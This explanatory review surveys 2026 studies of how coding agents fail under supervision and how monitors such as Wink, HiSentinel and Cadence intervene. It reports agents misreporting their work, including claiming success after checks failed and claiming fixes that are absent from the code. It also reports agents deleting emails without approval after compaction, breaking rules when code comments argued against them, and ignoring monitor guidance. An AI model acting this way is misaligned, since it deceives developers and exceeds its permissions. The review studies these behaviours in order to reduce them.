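In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) planted faults in code. Their framework, SWE-Touch, simulates a user who edits the project while the agent works on it. The main experiment tested nine models on 200 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects.

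The edits were deliberately wrong but looked plausible, and they changed seven lines on average. In the refund example, an edit might change a function to keep only the latest refund while the agent is trying to store them all. The researchers checked that each edit didn't solve the task and that a known correct repair would fail if added on top of it, so the agent had to remove or rework the edit to succeed. The simulated user made the edit when the agent reached the relevant code, sent a message about it, and could repeat this up to three times.

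On average, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points. The strongest models lost little. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. Others lost much more, including MiniMax M2.7, which had the third-best score when working alone but fell from 76.5% to 62.7%.

The wrong code caused this loss, rather than the intervention itself. When the simulated user made small edits that fitted the task, the average success rate of seven of the models changed by only 0.1 points. Messages without any edit changed the results of four models by between −2 and +3 points. These results therefore give developers little reason to avoid making sound corrections. Developers often edit alongside agents. Tan and colleagues found changes attributed to the user in 59% of SWE-chat sessions, but they don't report how many of those changes were mistakes.

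Of the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved alone, 63.3% ended with the faulty edit still in effect. Some agents may have kept the edit because they thought the user wanted it, a reason that wouldn't apply to an agent's own mistake. But when the researchers made the edit silently, all four models tested still lost 1 to 9.5 points. So faulty code can cause a later failure even when nobody has endorsed it.

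Extra model calls often didn't help. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, Opus 4.8 made about ten more calls per run but solved 46% of tasks instead of 56%. The difference is only five runs out of 50, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. GLM 5.1 made about 31 more calls and still solved slightly fewer tasks. An agent that works longer after a problem isn't necessarily getting closer to fixing it.

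### False reports that hide a fault

In the refund example, the developer spent two days on the export because the agent said it had checked the totals. Tang and colleagues found many such reports in real sessions. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how they arise. The researchers, who work at the coding-assistant company Explyt, ran agents on 16 Java tasks, each with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly rude. They then had GPT-5.4 review the full record of every session.

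Their published report on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview covers 32 sessions. The reviews found unverifiable or overstated claims about testing in 13, skipped steps or premature action in 11, and loops of failed or destructive edits in 10. One agent claimed success after two of the project's automatic checks failed. Another said it had fixed a bug, but the final code did not include the fix.

These counts are rough. When the same judge reviewed the same sessions for how pleasant the agent was to work with, it found inaccurate or poorly supported claims in 16 of them. The researchers haven't published a comparison with human reviewers. Gemini also ranked only 12th of 17 combinations of model and harness, and it scored 41 out of 100 for avoiding such pitfalls. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64 in the same harness. Better models still make these mistakes. GPT-5.5, for example, was faulted in some reviews for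 marking a task as done without reproducing the original failure.

Podivilov and colleagues did not measure how long a false report delays discovery. The simulated user chose to end 28 of Gemini's 32 sessions, but the work passed all the objective checks in only 23 of the 32. So the user ended at least five sessions in which the work failed a check, and may have been misled or given up. Each session was separate, so nobody later built on the faulty code.

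The claim that false reports create more work is plausible but untested here. A direct test would put the same fault in two sets of projects, have the agent admit the fault in one set and claim success in the other, and record how much code developers added before finding it.

### Errors that agents repair without help

Agents find and fix many errors before they lead to others. In a sample of SWE-Touch runs where the agent removed or replaced the user's last faulty edit, it solved the task 72% of the time. Opus 4.8 still solved 96% of the tasks it usually solved when working alone. In several of the AgentLens sessions, Gemini worked around an unreliable test tool by running the project's build program directly.

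A clear error message doesn't always lead an agent to correct its mistake. AgentLens also tested Kimi K2.6 through a provider whose software mishandled the model's tool calls. In 15 of 21 reviewed sessions, the agent kept sending nearly identical faulty calls after error messages had listed the missing fields. More testing doesn't guarantee a repair either. Among the SWE-Touch runs in which the agent acted against the faulty edit, the median number of tests run afterwards was one, whether or not the agent solved the task.

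An agent is therefore more likely to repair an error that produces a visible failure. If the shop's tests included a refund on a discounted order, the first card refund would fail, and the agent could correct it before copying the mistake to vouchers and bank transfers. The same test would pass with two refund fields, so somebody would still have to notice that design problem. The test also wouldn't help if the agent said it had run it but hadn't.

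None of these experiments had people correct an agent's own mistakes as they would in a normal session, so the results can't be used to estimate r, the cost model's rate of follow-on corrections. The harmless edits in SWE-Touch suggest that a sound correction adds few new errors, but this may not hold when the agent misunderstands the correction. Measuring how often that misunderstanding occurs would require an experiment with real corrections.

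## Experiments on whether instructions lose force in long sessions

An agent can break a rule late in a session for different reasons, some of them unrelated to the session's length. These violations look the same to a developer, who may conclude that the agent forgot the rule when the cause was something else.

### Five explanations for a broken rule

Suppose the developer of the online shop begins a session by asking for a short comment at the top of every new function. Three hours later, the newest functions have no comments. Perhaps the agent never followed the rule, and the developer has only just noticed. The rule may have lost influence as more text built up between it and the agent's current work. Compaction may have dropped it from the summary. Something newer or nearer may have outweighed it, such as a later request to keep the code short or a file full of uncommented functions.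 Or the newest functions may be one-line helpers, which the rule doesn't clearly cover.

| Explanation | Expected pattern over the session | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never followed the rule | Low compliance from the first opportunity | A hook or automatic check |
| The rule's influence weakened with distance | Gradual decline, with a recovery when somebody repeats the rule | A reminder close to the action |
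| Compaction removed the rule | A sudden drop after a compaction | Moving the rule to the rule file, or repeating it after each compaction |
| Newer text or nearby code outweighed it | A drop when the competing text appears, early or late | Stating which source takes precedence |
| The rule was ambiguous | Failures in the same kinds of case throughout | Rewording the rule |

The developer can check some of this by scrolling back. If the first function has no comment, the length of the session didn't cause the omission.

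An average compliance rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. For example, an agent might have ten rules that each come up equally often in every part of a session. If it always follows five and never follows the other five, compliance is 50% throughout. If compliance with each rule instead falls evenly from 90% at the start to 10% at the end, the average is also 50%.

The two cases call for different remedies. In the second case, a reminder halfway through might bring compliance back to 90%. If compliance then fell at the same rate, the average for the session would rise to 70%. In the first case, the agent breaks five of the rules even when they are fresh, so repeating them may not help. The commits that Voria and colleagues checked look more like the first case, since agents followed most rules either always or never.

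Plotting compliance over time distinguishes the two cases only if each rule comes up as often late in a session as early. Suppose an agent always follows five rules and never follows the others. If those five account for 80% of the opportunities to comply in the first half of a session and 20% in the second, compliance will fall from 80% to 20%, even though the agent treats each rule the same way throughout.

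### One rule in 1,650 sessions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a single rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule file told the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. A script can check for the comment exactly, and agents don't add it by accident, since none of 1,669 functions in sessions without a rule file had it.

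In each session, the agent started from a fresh copy of a web project and carried out one of five tasks in a single turn. The smallest task was to add one function that reports whether the program is running. The three largest typically involved 15 to 18 functions each.

McMillan used a factorial design, keeping the rule the same and varying four features of the files around it in planned combinations. The table gives the share of functions that had the comment.

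| Feature | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the rule file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter of the way down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

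None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, nor were any of the three combinations of features McMillan tested. Even an instruction in AGENTS.md to keep such comments out of function bodies made no detectable difference.

The strength of a null result as evidence depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one. With 50 sessions per version, the power to detect a shift of 15 percentage points was at least 98% for every feature. For a 10-point shift, it was 99% for position and for contradiction, 82% for the number of files, and 70% for length.

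A Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. There is no such support for position or the number of files, where effects smaller than about six points remain possible.

These results suggest that rule files do not stop working simply because they grow, at least up to 500 lines. The extra lines covered the usual topics of such files, but McMillan scored compliance with only one rule, so agents might still follow a smaller share of the rules as the list gets longer.

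The task affected compliance much more than the layout of the files did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, so the comparison can't show whether such work generally lowers compliance.

### A decline within the session

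McMillan also found that compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment. The odds of compliance (the chance that the agent adds the comment divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 5.6% lower on average with each further function. At that rate, an agent that complied 70% of the time would comply about 50% of the time 15 functions later.

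Results differed greatly between tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page and 4.5% on the sidebar, but showed no overall trend when the agent added a login system. The trend was also downward in a second, larger project and with another model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the drop in compliance came early. About two-thirds of the sessions with a rule file had at least one omission, and the first typically came at the fourth function. After the first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions. If the rule had dropped out of the context entirely, compliance would have been near zero, as it was in the sessions without a rule file.

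The decline also depended on the kind of file. On the analytics page, compliance in component files (the reusable parts of a page) was 98% among the first three functions of a session, 66% among the 4th to 15th, and 14% among the 16th to 23rd. In files that define whole pages or layouts, compliance stayed high throughout the session. If distance from the rule were the only cause, compliance in those files should have fallen too.

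Compliance may have declined because the functions themselves changed. McMillan found that their size, their place in the file and the share of one-line functions all shifted considerably over a session, but couldn't determine whether this caused the decline. An agent might add the comment to a full component but omit it from a one-line function that responds to a button. The rule would then be ambiguous about small functions, and compliance would fall because more of them came late in the session.

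The sessions were also short compared with those in which users complain that agents stop following instructions. The median session took 14 steps of the agent's loop, the user sent only one message, and the study didn't test compaction. The decline is therefore evidence about writing many functions in a row, and it may not carry over to a three-hour conversation.

### Accounts of fading with distance

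Builders of coding agents describe fading instructions as a familiar problem. In the March 2026 report on OpenDev, Bui attributes the fading to "attention decay" and describes reminders that appear just before the agent makes a relevant decision. The report is intended to share design decisions and lessons, and its list of contributions does not include measurements of how far compliance falls or how much of it the reminders restore.

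This is useful engineering experience, but it can't establish the cause. If an agent behaves better after a reminder, the rule may have lost force during the session, or the agent may have ignored it from the start and responded only when the harness repeated it at the right moment. Yang and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, which seldom ran a project's required checks until it received a message that it had skipped them.

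The idea that instructions lose force in long sessions is older than coding agents. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other, and found that the chatbots drifted from those instructions within eight rounds. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

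*Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on compaction, cites two newer findings. Gamage (2026) found that rules about what not to do ("omission constraints") weaken as a conversation gets longer, and attributes this to diluted attention. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) found that agents increasingly violate constraints on a program's structure as the number of requirements grows. The second result may have little to do with how far back in the session the constraints appeared, because an agent with more requirements also has a harder task.

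### Rules that compaction removes

Researchers can show that a rule was removed more easily than that it faded, because they can read the summary and check whether it still contains the rule. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild existing programs from their documentation and behaviour. The opening message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness's prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

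The first summary lacked an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that is dropped does not return. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Only sessions with many compactions have a thirtieth summary, so part of the rise may be due to a different mix of models in those sessions.

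Missing rules didn't explain the cheating, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Cheating could even cause rules to go missing, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat in which compaction had occurred. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints from the users' messages, and another to judge whether the next summary contained them. The summaries omitted about 19% of the constraints. The loss was 6.2% for descriptions of what to build, 35.9% for instructions about how to work, and 36.8% for things the agent should leave alone. A judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5%, so the exact figures depend on the judge.

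This difference matters for supervision because much of established practice consists of the two kinds of instruction that disappear most often. An agent that loses a feature description can often recover it from the code it has already written, but that code contains no trace of a request to leave the payment module alone. If 36% of process instructions disappeared at every compaction, only about a quarter would remain after three compactions unless the developer repeated them. The study measured only one compaction per session, so losses at later compactions could be larger or smaller.

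A team that judges compaction by whether the agent finishes the job may not notice any of this. In the benchmark tests, compacting earlier and more often made little difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because most of the information the models needed was in their files.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much greater losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. On average, summaries kept only 17% of the constraints inserted into long conversations. The researchers mostly used smaller, openly available models to write the summaries, and they built many of the conversations by joining separate ones on similar topics, so a rule stated at the top might have had little connection with the later tasks. But in recordings of coding agents working on real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints.

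Summaries also kept constraints more often when the conversation was short, when the constraint came near the end, or when the user had repeated it or marked it as important. None of these made retention reliable in long conversations. As in the SWE-chat sessions, process constraints were among the most likely to disappear.

In a separate experiment, an agent reviewed an email inbox and suggested messages to delete, under the instruction not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries did not (37%).

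The removal of the instruction probably explains only some of the deletions. When Wang and colleagues restated the constraint in the first message after compaction and kept the summary and inbox the same, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one published example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam messages. Such a summary could mislead the agent even with the original constraint next to it, so the deletions may be partly due to newer text outweighing an older rule.

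Rules in Claude Code's main rule file survive compaction, and many sessions end before any compaction. Both facts may help explain why Tang and colleagues attributed only about 4% of logged breakdowns to lost context.

### Code comments that argue against a rule

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents carried out 12 tasks in a row under a rule in AGENTS.md. Each rule favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security. In half of the conditions, the code contained comments in favour of breaking the rule. Some were written as casual suggestions from a colleague, and others as claims that lawyers or auditors required a change. The researchers shuffled the tasks in every run, so the hard ones weren't concentrated at the end.

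The comments had a strong effect. One rule told agents to send user records to a data system without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini never broke this rule without the comments, but broke it almost every time with them. Another rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. When comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini's violation rate for this rule rose from 0% at the first task to 100% by the ninth. Agents were much less likely to break rules that already favoured security.

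Violations tended to rise over the 12 tasks, but mostly when the comments were present. The agent had read more of these comments by the ninth task than by the first, so the rise could come from the accumulating arguments against the rule rather than from the length of the session itself.

The conditions without comments are a better test of distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule in them, but GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule requiring them to write passwords directly into the code. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these may have been failures to carry out the rule, because a second check found no sign that the agents had broken it deliberately. This is some of the better evidence for decay in a coding agent, since the task order was random and no comments argued against the rule, but it comes from ten runs per model in a small, artificial project.

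*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that, in a simulation of stock trading, all the models tested except GPT-4o-mini kept to their assigned goal over 30 steps, despite messages pressing them to abandon it. When the models took over a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed from the goal, most varied a good deal from run to run, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini held to the goal consistently. Similarly, in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, mistakes in the history caused more mistakes even though the length stayed the same. A long session may therefore be risky mainly because it has more room for bad examples.

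### Whether the latest instruction wins

If distance weakened rules steadily, models should usually follow an instruction near the end of the prompt over a conflicting one near the start. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested this in a pilot with nine older models and 916 runs. They put two conflicting rules in different places and swapped them, so that each rule appeared in each place equally often. The models followed rules in the system prompt (the harness's opening instructions to the model), the project's rule file and the user's message about equally often, and followed rules in descriptions of tools and skills less often.

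Distance alone does not easily explain the tie, because the user's message comes last in the prompt. The tie also departs from the AGENTS.md convention that the user's message takes precedence. However, the pilot used only four pairs of artificial rules, and the full ranking held for only six of the nine models individually. It also tested the effect of a rule's position in the prompt, not the effect of hours of work after it.

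The main benchmark offers better evidence on the first explanation, that the agent never followed the rule. Twelve newer models worked through 60 coding tasks of several turns each and followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Huang and colleagues also scored separately the rules that went against what agents did without the rule. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on these.

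Some apparent compliance is coincidence. An agent that happens to write short functions will seem to obey a rule requiring short functions until a task calls for a long one. The developer may then believe the rule has lost force, although it never influenced the agent.

The scores should be read with some caution because a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. A different judge, tried on 116 of those verdicts, agreed with the original only 62% of the time, little better than chance. The gap between ordinary rules and rules that went against the agent's habits was larger, at about 13 points, among verdicts from automatic checks alone. The main results combine all the turns of a task, so they don't show whether compliance fell as the task went on.

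### Old rules that agents still follow

Agents sometimes keep following a rule after it has become outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require print statements for status messages while every module used standard logging. Each convention was the outdated one in about half the projects, so an agent's general preference for logging couldn't determine the results.

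Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices and the existing code in 4.2%. The exceptions mainly involved storing amounts of money and handling configuration, where Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, usually after following the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

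These results make it less plausible that nearby code easily outweighs a written rule. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the rule file and the code reach the model. The harness presents the rule file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that hidden text in a file can't take control of an agent. The comments in the goal-drift experiment also arrived with the code, but they contained explicit orders and reasons, and many appealed to security or privacy. Ordinary code only shows what earlier programmers did. The two experiments also used different models, so the contrast isn't exact.

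Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, stating that existing code takes precedence over documentation, largely reversed the result. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it, and all the tests passed. The same sentence could do harm in a team that has just recorded a new convention in the rule file, because agents would follow the old code instead. The experiment did not test this case, since it included only files that were out of date.

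Outdated rules seem to be fairly common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 356 public repositories in which an automatic checker flagged 23% for references to missing code in their instruction files. When a rule is outdated, the person supervising the agent has to make the same correction in every session until somebody edits the file. Reminders would make this worse by repeating the wrong instruction.

### How far decay is established, and a test that would settle it

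There is good evidence that compliance can fall during a session and that compaction removes some instructions. It is much less certain that a rule loses force merely because more text follows it. The decline McMillan found may come from the kinds of function that agents write late in a session, and most of the goal drift occurred when comments argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the password rule even without such comments, but a few dozen runs on small models can't show that models generally do this.

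A better test would use the same rule and give the agent equal chances to break it early and late. A harness could give the agent 24 small tasks in one session, in random order, each requiring one new function of about the same size and kind. The opening message would contain an arbitrary rule like McMillan's comment, so that nobody could mistake habit for compliance. Each task would start from a fresh copy of the project, but the agent's earlier edits would still be in the conversation. In some sessions, the first 23 tasks should therefore be work to which the rule doesn't apply, so that any decline in compliance on the last task couldn't come from the agent copying its earlier omissions.

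Researchers would then randomly assign each session to one of four conditions: no change, a compaction after the 12th task, a reminder before the 13th, or both. They should also randomize whether the compaction summary includes the rule, because a model that leaves it out may differ in other ways from one that keeps it.

If the agent never follows the rule, compliance will be low from the first task. If distance weakens the rule, compliance will fall gradually without compaction and recover after the reminder. It should also recover after a compaction that keeps the rule, because the summary is much shorter than the conversation it replaces, which brings the rule closer. If the problem is that compaction removes the rule, compliance will drop only when the summary lacks it. An ambiguous rule would produce failures on the same tasks regardless of their order. To measure the effect of competing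 text, the researchers could choose a random point in some of the sessions and add a code comment that contradicts the rule.

Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 70% at the first task to 60% at the last, researchers would need up to about 350 sessions per condition, or 1,400 for all four, which is fewer than McMillan ran. They would need more sessions to split the compacted ones by whether the summary includes the rule. They would also have to repeat the experiment for other models, since Opus 4.6 complied about 13 percentage points less often than Sonnet 4.6 with the same rule file and tasks.

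## Trials of ways to reduce the human work

A remedy reduces the supervisor's work if people spend fewer minutes on work of the same quality. Fewer corrections don't guarantee this, because a remedy can also add work, for example alarms to answer or checks to maintain. Only one of the trials below, Meta's test of Wink, measured a change in what people did during ordinary work, and it counted interventions rather than minutes. The others mostly measured how many tasks the agent solved or how well it followed rules.

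### Redirecting the agent while it works

*Wink* describes a system that runs alongside a coding agent at Meta. Every few steps, the harness sends a copy of the session so far to a second language model, which looks for known kinds of failure while the agent keeps working. If the second model finds a failure, it writes a short instruction for correcting the problem. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks for an instruction and adds any it finds to the conversation as a reminder that the developer doesn't see.

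In one session, the developer asked for a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started collecting the changes and reading the code itself. The monitor flagged this and told the agent to call the tool in that mode, and the agent did.

The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred in about 43,000 recorded runs. Some runs had more than one kind, and 29% had at least one.

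| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | Ignoring a constraint that the developer stated | 16.0% |
| Failed tool calls | Repeating a call with invalid settings | 14.0% |
| Unrequested changes | Editing files unrelated to the request | 6.6% |
| Loops | Rereading the same unchanged file | 5.2% |

The agent recovered in 90.9% of the runs in which Wink intervened once and 79.1% of those in which it intervened several times. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps that followed. These figures probably overstate the effect of the guidance, because some agents recovered before it arrived and there was no comparison group. The 90.9% figure is also inflated because an agent that keeps failing is likely to trigger a second intervention, which moves its run into the other group.

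A separate test on live traffic did have a comparison group, in which the monitor recorded failures without sending guidance. The monitor detected failures in 18.6% of inspections in that group and 15.1% in the group with guidance, a reduction of nearly a fifth.

The effect on people was smaller still. In a 15-day trial with Wink switched on for half the traffic, engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%. For an engineer who normally intervenes five times per session, that is about one fewer intervention every five sessions. The reported results don't include code quality.

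Several things could explain why so many recoveries prevented so few interventions. Some interventions are planned steering, which no monitor can prevent. In other cases, an agent might have escaped a loop on its own before anyone stepped in. Wink's guidance can also lead an agent to end its turn and ask the developer what to do, which adds human work even when the question is justified. In a hand-labelled sample of runs that didn't recover, the most common reason (37%) was that the agent ignored the guidance.

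### Stopping an action before it runs

Wink's guidance arrives after the agent has acted. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a small model that evaluates each action before the harness carries it out. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the run to ask a person for information or permission.

During HiSentinel's training, a larger model was given recorded actions and what happened after them, and judged whether an intervention was worthwhile. HiSentinel, a smaller model, learned to reach the same judgement using only what was known before the action. GPT-5.5 produced the training labels, following the researchers' guidelines. Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed, so it is often debatable whether stepping in would help.

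The main test used 50 repair tasks and an agent running on Qwen3-Coder. The agent solved 15 tasks alone and 22 with HiSentinel. With HiSentinel, it solved eight tasks it had failed alone and failed one it had solved alone. Zhao and colleagues rated 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. With another monitor, SWE-PRM, the agent solved 10 tasks. SWE-PRM intervened 284 times, and only three of those interventions were beneficial.

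Chance could explain much of these differences. The agent solved 10 tasks when SWE-PRM ran on a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the same size HiSentinel used, but 16 when SWE-PRM ran on a model with 0.6 billion. HiSentinel's score also dropped from 22 to 18 when the researchers reused stored calculations between steps to save time, although this changed only 13 of 896 comparable decisions.

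A stronger agent gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33 tasks with HiSentinel and 30 without it, and used nearly 60% more tokens.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that missing a necessary intervention does more damage than raising a false alarm, because an agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on. But a false alarm that pauses the run takes up a person's time. On another 100 tasks, which left out important details, HiSentinel raised the number solved from 23 to 33. The trial didn't measure how long a person would need to answer HiSentinel's questions.

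### Deciding when to inspect

Inspecting every action uses a lot of computing, so *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how often it inspects the agent's work to how well the agent is doing. The first inspection comes after five steps. If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, Cadence gives it advice and waits two steps longer before the next inspection, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the proposed step, has the agent try again and goes back to inspecting every five steps.

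Wang and colleagues tested Cadence on 300 tasks with two agents. With Cadence, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to 42% for one agent and from 24% to 40% for the other. The agents solved at most 34% and 33%, respectively, with inspections at fixed intervals, a design modelled on Wink.

These large gains came when the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the monitor ran on a stronger model, GPT-5.2, so part of the benefit may come from consulting a better model. When the agent ran on GPT-5-mini, Cadence raised its success rate only from 48% to 53%. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to that agent's shorter runs, which left fewer chances to intervene.

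The flexible timing mainly saved computing. With the same kinds of response but an inspection every three steps, the first agent used 15% more tokens than with Cadence's own schedule. It solved 46% of tasks, which was slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues also examined 284 failures in which the agent hadn't simply run out of steps.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
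|---|---|
| The agent carried out good advice only in part | 39.4% |
| The monitor misdiagnosed the problem | 26.8% |
| The monitor found the cause but gave wrong or vague advice | 22.9% |
| The run ended before the first inspection | 8.1% |
| The agent ignored good advice | 2.8% |

In half of these failures, the monitor gave a wrong diagnosis or poor advice. A developer may then have to undo the monitor's mistake as well as the agent's. The trial measured only whether the final code passed the benchmark's tests, so the time needed for such repairs is unknown.

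### Turning written rules into checks

A program can block an action even if the agent ignores advice against it. In the invented shop project, a hook could enforce the rule about the migrations folder by rejecting edits to existing migrations and allowing new ones. So could a commit check, which examines the changed files before anyone saves them to the project's history. To enforce the testing rule, the harness could run the tests whenever the agent tried to finish.

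*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically converts rules into checks. The system first divides the rule file by its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites each rule as a complete statement and classifies it by the kind of check it needs. A coding agent writes the check, tries it on the project and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. The table gives examples from the rule file of the code editor Visual Studio Code.

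| Kind of rule | Example | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run a certain build command | A stand-in for the command examines each call and refuses forbidden ones |
| Code style | Leave out unnecessary brackets in short functions | A parser searches the code for the forbidden form |
| Structure | Put files only in certain subfolders | A program examines file locations and links between files |
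| Design | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model gives its opinion, which produces only a warning |

Sharma tested the system on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. A language model wrote the rule files from the projects' existing documentation and settings. When the agent had only the rule file, 67.0% of its changes contained no violations. With up to five rounds of feedback from the checks, the figure rose to 88.3%. The agent also solved more tasks, 172 instead of 159.

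The 88.3% is generous because the same checks provided the feedback and the final score. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real. If a check wrongly rejects good code, the agent may change the code just to satisfy the check, and the score will count this as compliance.

Sharma also reports that written feedback from a language model reduced the share of clean changes to 50.3%. That result needs confirmation, because the paper gives the same figures for these changes, 151 clean and an average of 1.01 violations, whether the checks or the reviewing model scored them. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree exactly, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

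Many rules can't become reliable checks. Of the 788 checks in the trial, 93 concerned design principles and could only produce warnings. A rule such as "keep the architecture clean" is too vague to test, and the system can't check a convention that nobody has written down. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers throughout the project. If the team meant something narrower, a developer has to reword the rule or add an exception.

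There is some evidence that automatic checks prevent repeated mistakes when the rule is one a program can test. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of old failures, an automatic check was the only fix that made a visible difference.

### Reminders and proof

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent prove that it followed each important rule. After the agent drafts a plan, another model adds the relevant rules to each step. The agent can't mark a step as complete until it has submitted evidence, such as the relevant lines of code, for every strict rule. For some rules, it also has to write and run a test.

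The researchers compared four setups on nine programming tasks, using the agent Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two software engineers scored the results.

| Setup | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% |
| The agent also marks each step as complete | 55% |
| The plan also contains the rules for each step | 68% |
| The agent also has to prove that it followed them | 80% |

Putting rules into the plan works much like a timed reminder, because the agent sees each rule again at the step where it applies. The increase from 51% to 68% is therefore evidence that reminders help, but it may not come from the repetition alone, because Zoro also improved the plans. For example, it added a step to update existing records after a database change.

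With the full system, compliance with procedural rules, such as asking before a destructive action, rose from 35% to 87%, and compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Procedural violations are hard to see in the finished code, so proof that an agent followed procedure could save a supervisor the most checking. However, each task ran only once in each setup, and the full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary work.

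Twelve experienced developers tried Zoro for 90 to 120 minutes each. All said they would use something like it, but five reported a higher mental load because they had to read a lot of text and switch between windows. The developers also had to choose which rules to enforce and to review the evidence, and most wrote notes to improve the rules. Ma and colleagues argue that this effort brings benefits in later sessions, but they didn't compare the time people spent with and without Zoro.

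One participant said that proof of compliance would remove the need to look inside the code and check each output. That would save time, but the agent supplies the evidence, and Ma and colleagues warn that developers who trust it too much may have false confidence. In that case, supervision takes less time because people check less, and the quality of the work may fall.

### Asking the developer less often

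Many developers want check-ins only at important moments. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, an agent that learns from the developer's earlier decisions when to ask. The program blocks any action the developer has forbidden, such as editing production settings, whatever the model proposes. It scores other actions from 0 to 1 using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, the developer's past approvals and refusals, and the model's confidence.

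In the published demonstration, Hedwig lets an action proceed without notifying the developer if it scores above 0.90. Actions that score between 0.20 and 0.90 also proceed, but are listed in a summary for the developer to read later. Hedwig requests approval beforehand only if the score is below 0.20. After each decision, it adjusts how much each feature counts towards the score. It becomes more likely to request approval for a sensitive file after three refusals, and less likely to do so for a minor file after five approvals.

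The middle band reduces interruptions by moving some of the checking to the end. If the score is roughly the chance that the developer would approve, Hedwig will carry out an action with a score of 0.30 even though the developer would probably refuse it. The developer then has to notice the action in the summary and undo it.

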